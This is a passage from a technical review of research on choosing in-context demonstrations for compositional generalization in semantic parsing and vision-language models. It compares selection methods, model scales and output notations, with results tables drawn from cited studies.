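The oracle version of similarity retrieval is stronger evidence against relying on similarity. It ranked examples by how closely their programs matched the correct one, which is about as good a measure of similarity as one could hope for. It still scored 0.0% on 0-C and 35.4% on COVR-10, where random demonstrations scored 69.4%, so a more accurate measure would not have been enough.

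### Why four demonstrations can match 24

Codex did about as well with four demonstrations from Cover-LS as with 24 similar ones. In the Texas example, two well-chosen demonstrations contained every pair of neighbouring symbols in the answer, while similarity retrieval spent three of its four places on the same template. Longer prompts repeat themselves too. Levy and colleagues measured what 24 demonstrations contained on 8-C:

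| Selection | Symbols of the answer covered | Local structures of the answer covered | Different local structures in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 93.1% | 70.0% | 2,139 | 34.0% |
| Determinantal point process | 96.6% | 76.1% | 4,212 | 44.0% |
| Cover-LS | 95.0% | 86.8% | 3,647 | 53.3% |

All three methods showed Codex nearly all the symbols it needed, so vocabulary alone can't explain the 19-point advantage of Cover-LS over similarity. Variety doesn't fully explain it either, because the determinantal point process supplied the most varied prompts and came second. Accuracy rises with the share of the answer's structures that appear in the prompt. This is only a correlation across three methods, but it fits the oracle results.

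Coverage did help with harder requests. The requests that Codex got right only with Cover-LS were more likely to contain a local structure missing from the training set than the ones it got right with similar demonstrations. These structures were even more common in the requests it got wrong with both methods. Choosing different training examples cannot show the model a structure that is in none of them.

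Some errors had little to do with coverage. With both similar demonstrations and Cover-LS, 41.4% of the wrong answers on 8-C had the same template as one of the demonstrations.

### Training on similar demonstrations

The most damaging effect of similar demonstrations appeared when Levy and colleagues changed the model's weights. They fine-tuned T5 with three demonstrations in each prompt and varied how they chose them in training and at test time. These are the results on GeoQuery:

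| In training | At test time | Random split | Template split | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.5% | 83.8% | 8.7 points |
| Similar | Similar | 90.7% | 54.7% | 36.0 points |
| Random | Similar | 93.0% | 84.6% | 8.4 points |
| Covering single symbols | Covering local structures | 93.1% | 85.9% | 7.2 points |

With similar demonstrations throughout, accuracy on the template split fell from 83.8% to 54.7%, while accuracy on the random split fell by less than two points. Levy and colleagues attribute the drop to over-copying. During training, a very similar demonstration often contains most of the answer, so the model learns to copy large pieces of it. Copying still works on a random split but fails on a compositional split because the demonstrations contain nothing suitable to copy.

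The damage comes from training, because a model trained with random demonstrations was not harmed by similar ones at test time. Levy and colleagues avoided the problem by making the training demonstrations less helpful. During training, they picked a random example containing each symbol in the program, and they chose examples by larger structures only at test time. This slightly beat using no demonstrations on the template split and raised accuracy on 8-C from 9.7% to 30.5%. It showed little benefit on a random split.

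### Which kind of similarity helps?

Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity. In *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at which properties of the demonstrations matter. They built a test suite, CoFe, from the sentences and logical formulas of COGS. Each of its 4,785 test items has ten demonstrations from a pool of 24,155. The demonstrations must contain every word of the test item but not the combination being tested. In the test item "A visitor in the pile rolled a resident", for example, "in the pile" describes the subject, while in the demonstrations such phrases describe only objects.

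They ranked candidates with a score based on the parse trees of the sentences and formulas:

score = 100 × shared words + shared structures − 0.01 × depth

The large weight on words ensures that the demonstrations cover the vocabulary first. The second term rewards structural similarity. In some experiments it counted only structures that earlier demonstrations had not shown, which favours diversity. The last term favours simple examples, those with shallow trees. An and colleagues switched terms on and off to test each property separately. The score uses the test item's correct formula, so this is oracle selection.

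Structural similarity raised average accuracy for all six OpenAI models they tried, by 15 to 22 points. The best was code-davinci-002, the version of Codex that Levy and colleagues used:

| Kind of new combination | Words covered | Words covered, similar structure |
|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new grammatical role | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| Known verb in a new sentence pattern | 77.1% | 99.7% |
| Known phrase in a new grammatical role | 60.8% | 65.3% |
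| Longer chains of clauses | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 12.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 60.9% | 75.6% |

CoFe doesn't test familiar combinations, so it can't directly measure the gap between those and new ones. But an accuracy of 99.8% leaves hardly any room for a gap. Well-chosen demonstrations nearly solved the problem for single words in new positions, at least when the correct answer was used to choose them. These were also the easiest categories, since a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, already scored 93.6% and 97.9% on them.

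The other two properties helped with recombining phrases, which was harder. More diverse demonstrations brought considerable gains, and simple demonstrations beat complex ones by about ten points. Neither property made much difference on long chains and deep nesting. The test items in those categories repeat a structure up to 12 times, but no example in the pool repeats one more than twice. On the nested items, the models often got the structure roughly right but filled in wrong words.

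Accuracy on CoFe also depended partly on the resemblance between the English words and the symbols in the formulas. For example, the formula for a sentence about a cat contains the symbol CAT. When An and colleagues replaced such symbols with random letters, so that "cat" became MXR, average accuracy fell by roughly 28% to 35% in the three models they report, even though the demonstrations still gave the meaning of every invented symbol. The models also made more mistakes in the pattern of brackets and commas, which doesn't depend on the words.

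### Coverage without a trained guesser

Cover-LS needs a T5 model trained on each dataset. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, removed that requirement by covering the words of the request instead. They adapted BERTScore to find the closest match in a demonstration for each word in the request. Its embeddings depend on context, so they capture some of how a word is used.

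The usual approach adds up these matches for each demonstration and takes the highest totals. Gupta and colleagues score a whole set instead:

coverage of a set = the sum, over the words of the request, of the best match that any demonstration in the set provides

Suppose the request is "cut celery", with invented match scores. "Cut onion" and "cut onions" each score 1 for "cut" and 0.5 for "celery", a total of 1.5. "Wash celery" scores 0.4 and 1, a total of 1.4. If there is room for two demonstrations, scoring each example separately selects the two about onions. A set's score counts only the best match for each word, so those two together still score 1.5, while "cut onion" and "wash celery" together score 2. The program builds the set greedily, adding whichever example raises the score most, and begins a new round when no example raises it further.

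Gupta and colleagues tested this on SMCalFlow-CS, using Codex with eight demonstrations and a simplified version of the programs:

| Selection | Single domain | 32-C | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9% | 7.4% | 24.5 points | 77% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 54.7% | 11.9% | 42.8 points | 78% |
| BM25 | 65.4% | 29.4% | 36.0 points | 55% |
| BERTScore matches, scored separately | 72.5% | 31.5% | 41.0 points | 57% |
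| BERTScore matches, scored as a set | 75.7% | 61.2% | 14.5 points | 19% |

Every method that scored examples separately widened the absolute gap, and cosine similarity did not narrow the relative gap either. But BM25 narrowed both gaps on 32-C in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, so the effect of similarity depends on details such as the number of demonstrations and the program format.

The methods in the last two rows use the same word matches and differ only in that one scores the demonstrations as a set. Doing so added 3.2 points on familiar requests and 29.7 on new combinations. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the gap depends on how the demonstrations fit together.

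Set-level coverage may select an otherwise less relevant example to cover a missing word. It also depends on the important features of the task appearing in the wording of the request, which they often don't in tasks outside semantic parsing. When the small model GPT-Neo judged whether film reviews were positive, it scored 90.9% with similar examples scored individually, 86.9% with random examples, and 61.5% with examples chosen as a set.

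### Later tests of coverage

By 2025, researchers had to use other models. Long, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval*, replaced Codex with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and trained a retriever that chooses demonstrations one at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. The retriever first learns from sequences of examples that cover the structures of known answers. It then learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the model's program shares more local structures with the correct one. These are the GeoQuery results with four demonstrations, averaged over the three versions of the template and compound divergence splits:

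| Selection | Random split | Template | Compound divergence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| BM25 | 72.1% | 37.4% | 46.0% | 27.9% |
| Trained step-by-step retriever | 78.2% | 47.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Cover-LS with the correct program | 71.0% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 49.2% |

BM25 again raised accuracy on every split, but the absolute gap on the template split grew from 3 points to 35, and the relative gap from 25% to 48%. The trained retriever beat BM25 on every split but narrowed the absolute gap only on the template split, to 31 points. On the other two splits, it raised the two accuracies being compared by about the same amount. Oracle Cover-LS had much smaller gaps, partly because it scored slightly lower on the random split. These results come from a different model and only four demonstrations, so they can't show whether later models depend on coverage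 more or less than Codex did.

Choosing similar demonstrations did even more harm on COVR-10. Long and colleagues report 24.6% accuracy with random demonstrations and 1.7% with those chosen by BM25. Their own retriever scored 36.2%, and oracle Cover-LS scored 66.7%.

One result from the same year looks more like a closed gap. Kothyari, Sarawagi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances*, added fragments of the training examples to the pool. They cut each program into smaller ones and had GPT-4 write a request for each that stayed close to the original wording. A demonstration can then show only the part that is needed. With ten demonstrations chosen for coverage from this larger pool, GPT-4o scored 89.0% on GeoQuery's random split, 91.5% on the template split and 90.8% on the compound divergence split. Only the length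 split was lower, at 82.4%.

These scores count a program as correct if it returns the right answer, even if its text differs from the reference. The random split may also not have been an easy baseline. Kothyari and colleagues kept only training examples whose programs were at least three levels deep, which cut that pool from 600 examples to 208 before they added the fragments. This probably removed the closest matches for test questions with simpler programs, so some combinations that were meant to be familiar no longer were. Mistral's much weaker 7-billion-parameter model also did better on the template and compound divergence splits than on the random one, which suggests that the set-up explains some of the reversal.

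The fragments themselves helped GPT-4o on the harder splits. With five demonstrations, its score rose from 73.6% with Cover-LS to 81.0% with the fragments on the length split, and from 80.7% to 85.4% on compound divergence, while the random split barely changed. Kothyari and colleagues were concerned that recent models might have seen these datasets in training. They tried to limit this for SMCalFlow by translating the programs' function names into other languages, but the GeoQuery scores have no such safeguard.

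## Does the gap shrink with larger models or a more familiar output language?

In tests from 2022, larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy on new combinations, but the gap in percentage points often grew. Changing the output language had a bigger effect. *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for Python instead of rare query languages and described the available functions in the prompt. The model then did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so some of the gap in earlier experiments may come from unfamiliar notation rather than trouble combining parts.

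### The same questions with different demonstrations

Hosseini and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap would eventually disappear as models grew. They took both questions and demonstrations from each half of a compositional split, which gives four conditions:

| | Demonstrations from the training half | Demonstrations from the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training half | Familiar | New |
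| Questions from the test half | New | Familiar |

Their formula averages the two conditions of each kind:

relative gap = (average familiar accuracy − average new accuracy) / average familiar accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60% of the training-half questions right with demonstrations from the same half and 45% with demonstrations from the other half. On the test-half questions, which are harder, it gets 40% with demonstrations from the same half and 25% with demonstrations from the other. The averages are 50% for same-half demonstrations and 35% for other-half demonstrations, a relative gap of 30%. If the demonstrations always came from the training half, the comparison would be between 60% and 25%, a relative gap of 58%, and most of that difference would come from the harder questions. The four-way design avoids this because the harder questions lower one score in each average.

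To choose the demonstrations, a program first picked examples containing the rarest words and symbols of the question and its correct answer until it had covered them all, then filled the remaining places at random. This is a form of oracle selection, because it uses the correct answer, but it doesn't select the most similar examples. With ten demonstrations, the prompts covered all the vocabulary in every condition, so missing words or symbols can't explain the gaps at that prompt length.

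Hosseini and colleagues tested OPT, BLOOM and CodeGen models ranging from 350 million to 6–7 billion parameters, along with two sizes of Codex. On GeoQuery's template split, the relative gap was smaller for larger models in all four families. Codex and CodeGen, which specialise in code, also had smaller gaps and higher accuracy on new combinations. They suggest that training on code may help because GeoQuery's programs resemble code. Their comparison can't isolate that effect, since the families differ in other ways and the Codex models were also the largest.

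Only Codex scored above 1% on CFQ and SCAN. Going from one demonstration to ten narrowed its relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but widened it on SCAN. The gap may have widened on SCAN because its grammar is small, so a few extra demonstrations from the right half are quite likely to contain the needed pattern.

The relative gap can stay about the same even when a model gets many more new combinations right. On SCAN, the larger Codex model got about 16% of new combinations right and the smaller one about 2%, but their relative gaps were similar, so the larger model must have been roughly eight times as accurate on familiar combinations too.

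### Up to 540 billion parameters

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested much larger models. They gave three sizes of Google's PaLM as many similar demonstrations as would fit in 1,920 tokens (word pieces), which was about 12 to 15 for CFQ and 40 to 60 for GeoQuery. These are the exact-match scores for the smallest and largest models, averaged where a split has several versions:

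| Compositional split | 8B: familiar, new | 540B: familiar, new | Absolute gap, 8B to 540B | Relative gap, 8B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 44.8%, 32.1% | 77.1%, 58.8% | 12.7 to 18.3 points | 28% to 24% |
| CFQ, compound divergence | 15.3%, 1.0% | 55.0%, 8.4% | 14.3 to 46.6 points | 94% to 85% |
| GeoQuery, template | 63.2%, 30.0% | 86.8%, 76.6% | 33.2 to 10.2 points | 52% to 12% |
| GeoQuery, compound divergence | 63.2%, 42.5% | 86.8%, 63.6% | 20.7 to 23.2 points | 33% to 27% |
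| GeoQuery, length | 63.2%, 28.8% | 86.8%, 57.9% | 34.4 to 28.9 points | 54% to 33% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32-C | 32.5%, 2.5% | 59.2%, 11.7% | 30.0 to 47.5 points | 92% to 80% |

The relative gap shrank on every split, which agrees with the trend Hosseini and colleagues found. The absolute gap shrank on only two splits, and it more than tripled on CFQ because the larger model gained 40 points on familiar combinations and 7 on new ones. The larger model came close to removing the gap only on the template split.

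Qiu and colleagues did not test random demonstrations, so we can't tell from their results whether similar examples affect the gap differently in larger models. They did test oracle selection, which ranked examples by the pairs of linked symbols they shared with the correct program. It raised the largest model's accuracy on 32-C from 11.7% to 45.6%, but accuracy on familiar requests also rose, from 59.2% to 85.6%, leaving an absolute gap of 40 points. On COGS, CFQ and the template split, oracle selection widened the absolute gap.

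Prompting also compared poorly with training. The table below shows accuracy on new combinations for PaLM, prompted with similar demonstrations, and for Google's T5, trained in two ways. Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while prompt tuning keeps them fixed and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input.

| Compositional split | T5 60M, fine-tuned | T5 11B, fine-tuned | T5 11B, prompt-tuned | PaLM 540B, prompted |
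|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 88.7% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 58.8% |
| CFQ, compound divergence | 27.8% | 36.7% | 38.1% | 8.4% |
| GeoQuery, template | 82.5% | 82.5% | 87.7% | 76.6% |
| GeoQuery, compound divergence | 68.3% | 67.6% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| GeoQuery, length | 40.3% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 57.9% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32-C | 58.6% | 59.2% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The smallest T5 beat PaLM, a model 9,000 times its size, on every split except length. It had far more data to learn from, since fine-tuning on CFQ used nearly 96,000 examples and each PaLM prompt held about a dozen. But making fine-tuned T5 larger helped little and made some errors more common. Asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team and invited its members, while the 11-billion-parameter version created an event called "Team Meeting". Qiu and colleagues found no such increase in errors with prompting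 or prompt tuning.

Prompt tuning improved more with model size than fine-tuning did. On GeoQuery's compound divergence split, the largest T5 had a gap of 12.4 points with prompt tuning and 25.3 with fine-tuning. This didn't hold on SMCalFlow-CS, where the prompt-tuned model got none of the combined requests right when the training set included only eight such requests.

Some of PaLM's errors were about notation. In COGS, "a boy", "the boy" and "James" each take a different form in the output. Fine-tuned models learned the distinction, but prompted PaLM often got it wrong, even with many examples of each form in the prompt. These errors lowered its accuracy by 29 points. These scores are for a simplified version of the COGS formulas. The original version also labels each entity with its position in the sentence, and every method did worse with it.

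### One query in two languages

Bogin and colleagues tested the effect of notation directly. One of their GeoQuery examples is "How high is the highest point in the largest state?" In FunQL, the query language GeoQuery normally uses, the answer is:

`answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))`

Reading from the inside out, the program takes all the states, picks the largest, finds the places located in it, picks the highest of those and returns its elevation. A model that has rarely seen FunQL has to work out from the demonstrations that `loc_2` finds things inside a state, and that `place` must come between `loc_2` and `highest`. The Python version has two lines. The first finds the state with the greatest size:

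`largest_state = max(geo_model.states, key=lambda x: x.size)`

The second looks up the elevation of that state's highest point:

`return largest_state.high_point.elevation`

The code that models are trained on contains many examples of `max` used this way. Only names such as `states`, `size` and `high_point` are specific to the task, and these can be listed in a domain description, a block of text at the start of the prompt. It gives the available object types, their properties and the functions that act on them, without showing how the functions work.

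GPT-3.5 received ten demonstrations, chosen at random and kept the same for every test question. Bogin and colleagues counted a program as correct if running it gave the right result:

| Test set | Query language | Query language, with description | Python | Python, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random split | 37.6% | 61.0% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GeoQuery, template | 34.2% | 41.5% | 54.6% | 84.4% |
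| GeoQuery, compound divergence | 43.5% | 52.5% | 67.1% | 84.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 31.0% | 39.4% | 57.3% | 80.7% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, familiar requests | 42.9% | 40.7% | 58.0% | 69.2% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 0-C | 7.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| Overnight, random split | 34.0% | 38.8% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Overnight, template | 23.1% | 23.2% | 69.2% | 72.9% |

(Overnight consists of questions about people in a social network.)

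With Python and a description, the largest gap is 3.7 points, on GeoQuery's length split. On 0-C, where the pool contains no combined requests, the gap is 2.5 points, compared with 20.0 for the original query language and a description. Accuracy rose on both familiar and new combinations.

On GeoQuery's template split, having the model write Python raised accuracy by 20 points but left an 18-point gap, which closed only when the prompt also listed the functions. Ten fixed demonstrations often leave out a function that the answer needs, and a model can't learn that function's name from its experience with Python.

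On GeoQuery, Python beat FunQL with random, similar and covering demonstrations, so choosing better demonstrations did not remove Python's advantage. With a description, a single Python demonstration was enough for about 80% accuracy on one of the compositional splits. Much of what demonstrations normally supply may therefore be information about the language.

### How notation could widen the gap

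An unfamiliar notation is likely to reduce accuracy more on new combinations than on familiar ones. As with the kitchen scenes, the model can sometimes copy a familiar combination from a demonstration without having learned the language. To build a new one, it has to follow rules such as which function can go inside which, so it could interpret the question correctly and still write the wrong output.

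Exact-match scoring may account for part of the gap. Hosseini and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used exact match, which rejects a correct program if it differs from the reference. For example, to count the rivers in Colorado, GPT-3.5 used the function for rivers that cross a state, while the reference used the function for rivers located in it. With FunQL and a description, GPT-3.5 scored 61.0% on GeoQuery's random split when Bogin and colleagues ran the programs, but 27.6% by exact match. If familiar demonstrations show which of two equivalent forms the reference uses, exact match will exaggerate the gap.

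Familiarity depends on more than how common a language is. Scala makes up 0.1% of the Stack, a large collection of public code, and JavaScript makes up 19.6%, but models did roughly as well with both as with Python. They did worse with the query language SQL, which makes up 4.9%. Bogin and colleagues also tried a rare, simplified language for SMCalFlow whose function calls look like ordinary code. With a description, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% on familiar requests and 63.9% on 0-C, so a rare language can leave no gap if it looks enough like code. Shortening Overnight's query language without changing its style helped only slightly.

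The Python results have other possible explanations. The Python version of GeoQuery is simpler in places. For example, a state's `high_point` property replaces three nested FunQL functions in the example above. Also, the compositional splits hold out combinations of FunQL functions, and two programs that differ in FunQL may look much the same in Python. Some test items could therefore be less new in Python than in FunQL.

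The baseline was also unusual because ten random demonstrations give little help with any particular question, even on a random split, so the "familiar" combinations were often missing from the prompt too. With FunQL and no description, GPT-3.5 had a gap of only 3.4 points on the template split and did better on compound divergence than on the random split. The results on 0-C are stronger evidence because the original gap there was large, but the Python score varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points over three runs.

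These results also do not settle whether the model combines parts in a new way. Filtering a list and then taking its maximum may be absent from GeoQuery's training set, but it is ordinary Python. Bogin and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement comes from generalisation and how much from memorised code. The difference may not matter to someone building a system, and switching the output to Python and adding a description to the prompt is a better first step than a more elaborate way of choosing demonstrations.

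StarCoder, a weaker open model for code, closed less of its gap than GPT-3.5 did. With five demonstrations, a description and Python as the output language, it scored 43.7% on familiar SMCalFlow requests and 33.2% on 0-C. Both models used the same notation, so model ability still mattered.

### Newer models on the same datasets

Tests from 2025 and 2026 update parts of this picture, though the models in them are well behind the best ones now available. The trend towards smaller relative gaps in stronger models still holds on GeoQuery. Kothyari and colleagues gave four models five demonstrations chosen by Cover-LS:

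| Model | Random split | Length split | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 58.9% | 32.3% | 26.6 points | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.8% | 35.6% | 20.2 points | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 50.9% | 26.3 points | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 73.6% | 12.7 points | 15% |

GPT-4o had the smallest gap on both measures. The exact gap sizes are uncertain because the reduced demonstration pool probably lowered scores on the random split.

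The near-zero scores on SCAN are out of date. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models five to eight demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3 got about 92% of the commands right, GPT-4o got 83%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 25%. The researchers warn that SCAN may have been in the models' training data, and they did not compare familiar combinations with new ones. The scores therefore show that the task has become easier for models, but they don't measure the gap.

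COGS remained much harder in the same study. With ten demonstrations, DeepSeek-V3 scored 30.8% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 36.0%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored lower, at 24.0% and 10.6%. Zheng and colleagues took the demonstrations from the COGS test data, so a mismatch between training and test combinations can't fully explain the low scores. The scores are consistent with the notation being hard to learn from a few examples. PaLM scored 58.8% in 2022, but it had more than 50 similar demonstrations and the simplified formulas, so the results aren't directly comparable.

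Fine-tuning newer models has had mixed results. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four of the older datasets. On CFQ's compound divergence splits, the two models averaged 81.1% and 78.7%, compared with 53.4% for fine-tuned PaLM 62B in 2022. Even if they answered every familiar question correctly, their absolute gaps would be at most about 21 points, less than half of PaLM's.

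GeoQuery's template split showed no such improvement. Llama scored 50.4% and Qwen 73.7%, both below the smallest T5 in the 2022 experiments. On SCAN commands that need longer outputs than any in training, the two models scored 11.9% and 18.4%. Fu and Liu then added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates eight answers to each training question and receives a reward for those that match the reference. This raised the SCAN scores to 18.5% and 22.7%, and a reward that also gave partial credit brought Llama to 23.4%. Most of the gains on the other datasets were under five points.

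## Do similar examples help vision-language models with new combinations?

Similar examples helped older vision-language models with new combinations, mainly when researchers matched the questions rather than the images. In the most direct test, from 2024, eight demonstrations with similar questions raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points over random ones, and adding image similarity to the ranking reduced that gain. For 26 somewhat newer models tested on a wider range of tasks, similar demonstrations worked about as well as random ones. As with the kitchen videos, nobody compared random and similar demonstrations on both familiar and new combinations, so the effect on the gap between the two is unknown.

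### Two meanings of "compositional"

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers call at least two different abilities of these models "compositional".

One ability is answering questions about combinations missing from the demonstration pool. For example, the pool might have questions about a stone wall and a bronze statue but none about a stone statue. The semantic parsing tasks test this same ability.

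The other task is working out which word describes which thing. The model gets an image and two captions, such as "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat", and has to pick the correct one. Both captions use the same words, so a model that only checks whether the words fit the image can't choose between them. The combinations don't need to be new. A similar demonstration may not help much, because a picture of another black dog doesn't show which animal is black in this one.

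Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Compositional Generalization for Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the first ability. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026), in *FEWMMBENCH*, included the second among nine kinds of task. Four other studies are relevant but test neither ability directly:

- Dang, Le and colleagues (2024), in *SADL*, use "compositional" for questions that take several steps to answer.
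- Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, used general questions about images, some of which need reasoning.
- Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, used general questions and photographs of birds and flowers to identify.
- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used images that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs.

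Most of them measured only accuracy:

| Study | Compares similar with random demonstrations? | Measures a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Dogan and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Yes, on one dataset | Between common and rare answers, on another dataset |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Between ordinary and altered images |

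### Questions with new phrases

Li and colleagues built their test set, GQA-ICCG, from GQA, a large collection of questions about real photographs. They used a parser to list the words and phrases in each example. They chose test questions from GQA's validation set that combined words from the training set in ways the training set did not. For each word in each test question, they picked ten random training examples containing it as candidate demonstrations. This gave them 10,000 test questions and 48,103 candidates.

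Some of the new combinations are only slightly new. One test question is whether a stone statue is "in the bottom or in the top part" of the image. A demonstration chosen for it has the same question about another stone statue, with "top" and "bottom" swapped. In cases like this, only the wording of a longer phrase seems to be new, so the test is probably easier than a split that keeps "cut" and "pepper" apart.

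These are the scores with eight demonstrations. "Text coverage" is An and colleagues' method, which ignores the image, and "Text and image coverage" is the method Li and colleagues propose.

| Model | Random | Similar question | Similar question and image | Text coverage | Text and image coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 4B | 38.5% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 51.7% |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | 43.6% | 46.8% | 45.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
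| Otter 7B | 38.0% | 46.7% | 45.4% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| FROMAGe 6.7B | 36.4% | 38.3% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| IDEFICS 9B | 50.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 52.4% | 53.8% |

Choosing demonstrations with similar questions worked better than choosing them at random for every model. Choosing them for coverage worked better still, as it usually did in semantic parsing. Averaging image similarity into the score made all five models less accurate than using question similarity alone. The same happened with four demonstrations.

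The new method builds on the score that An and colleagues used for COGS. A captioning model, BLIP-2, first describes each image in a sentence, so that the program can treat images as text. The program then picks the demonstration with the highest score, updates the list of what is already covered, and repeats:

score = 100 × (words covered − 0.05 × redundancy) + structures covered − 0.04 × depth

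Words and structures count only if no earlier demonstration has covered them. The new term, redundancy, is the number of words that appear in either the demonstration's question or its image's caption, but not both. Take the question "Is there a zebra on top of the field?" with the caption "A herd of zebras grazing in a field". Counting only the main words, "zebra" and "field" appear in both, while "top", "herd" and "graze" appear in one, so redundancy is 3. The highest redundancy in the dataset is 19, which gives a penalty of 0.95, less than the value of one covered word. The penalty therefore matters only when two demonstrations cover the same number of words.

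Li and colleagues argue that redundant visual content is the main obstacle for vision-language models, but the penalty itself did little. They added the criteria one at a time for OpenFlamingo 4B:

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random) | 38.5% |
| Cover the words | 45.1% |
| Avoid repeating words | 45.7% |
| Prefer low redundancy | 45.8% |
| Cover the sentence structures | 48.6% |
| Avoid repeating structures | 51.2% |
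| Prefer simple sentences | 51.7% |

Penalising redundancy raised the score by about 0.1 points, which is well within chance, and rewarding it lowered the score by about 0.9. Sentence structure mattered much more. Li and colleagues chose the details of the method by comparing versions on the test questions with this same model. This may partly explain why the method leads text coverage by 5.3 points with this model but by less than 1.5 points with OpenFlamingo 9B, Otter and IDEFICS.

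GQA-ICCG has no matching set of familiar combinations, so these results can't show whether similar examples changed the gap between familiar and new combinations. Li and colleagues also tested three of the same models on an ordinary split of VQA v2, another set of questions about photographs. With four demonstrations, using similar questions instead of random ones improved scores more on GQA-ICCG than on VQA v2 for OpenFlamingo 4B (5.0 points against 3.2) and IDEFICS (1.2 against −0.1), but less for OpenFlamingo 9B (7.1 against 9.9). The datasets differ in too many ways to treat this as a measure of the gap.

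### Why image similarity is a poor guide

Researchers usually find similar images by comparing embeddings from an encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP. The encoder processes the image without the question, so each image has the same embedding whatever the question is about.

Suppose, to simplify, that an embedding has only four numbers and that the animal in an image counts twice as much as the setting:

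| Image | Dog | Cat | Indoors | Outdoors | Cosine similarity to test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test image: dog indoors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Candidate: dog outdoors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Candidate: cat indoors | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

No single ranking can be right for both "What animal is this?" and "Is the image indoors?" The dog outdoors is the better demonstration for the question about the animal. The cat is better for the question about the setting, but the dog still ranks first by a wide margin.

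Li and colleagues give a real example with the second question. An image with a dog but the wrong setting had a CLIP similarity of 0.70 to the test image, and one with the right setting but no dog had 0.57. The dog was irrelevant to the question, but it made the first image rank higher. OpenFlamingo answered wrongly with the more similar image in its prompt and correctly with the less similar one. In both cases, it gave the same answer as the demonstration.

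Text retrieval has less of this problem because people leave most irrelevant details out of their questions, while a photograph includes whatever was in front of the camera. Dang and colleagues give the same reason for their retrieval method, which first finds training examples with similar questions and then picks from these the ones with the most similar images.

New combinations make the problem worse, because the nearest images will probably share the most prominent part of the scene and lack the rest. As with text, they may also be near-duplicates of one another. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, describe this redundancy when a model estimates a number from a photograph, such as a person's age. Their selector, trained to balance similarity and variety, did better on factual estimates, but the nearest images still worked best for matters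 of taste.

The tests on GQA-ICCG separate the contributions of image and question. When Li and colleagues chose demonstrations only by the overlap between image captions, OpenFlamingo 4B scored 38.6%, the same as with random ones. Choosing demonstrations to cover the caption words without repetition lowered the score to 35.8%, while choosing them by the overlap between questions raised it to 43.7%. The best way of covering words compared the demonstration's question with both the test question and the test image's caption, and ignored the demonstration's image. Captions leave out much of an image, so these comparisons may underestimate how much better image descriptions could help.

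Choosing demonstrations by image similarity works very well when the answer depends on the image as a whole. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 32 demonstrations on identifying bird species (CUB), answering questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), and answering questions that blind people asked about their own photographs (VizWiz).

| Model | CUB: random, similar images | OK-VQA: random, similar images | VizWiz: random, similar images |
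|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0%, 65.4% | 24.8%, 26.7% | 51.8%, 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.3%, 76.4% | 33.6%, 36.9% | 70.1%, 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 15.8%, 72.3% | 41.5%, 42.6% | 74.5%, 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.3%, 82.2% | 41.7%, 43.7% | 76.1%, 73.8% |

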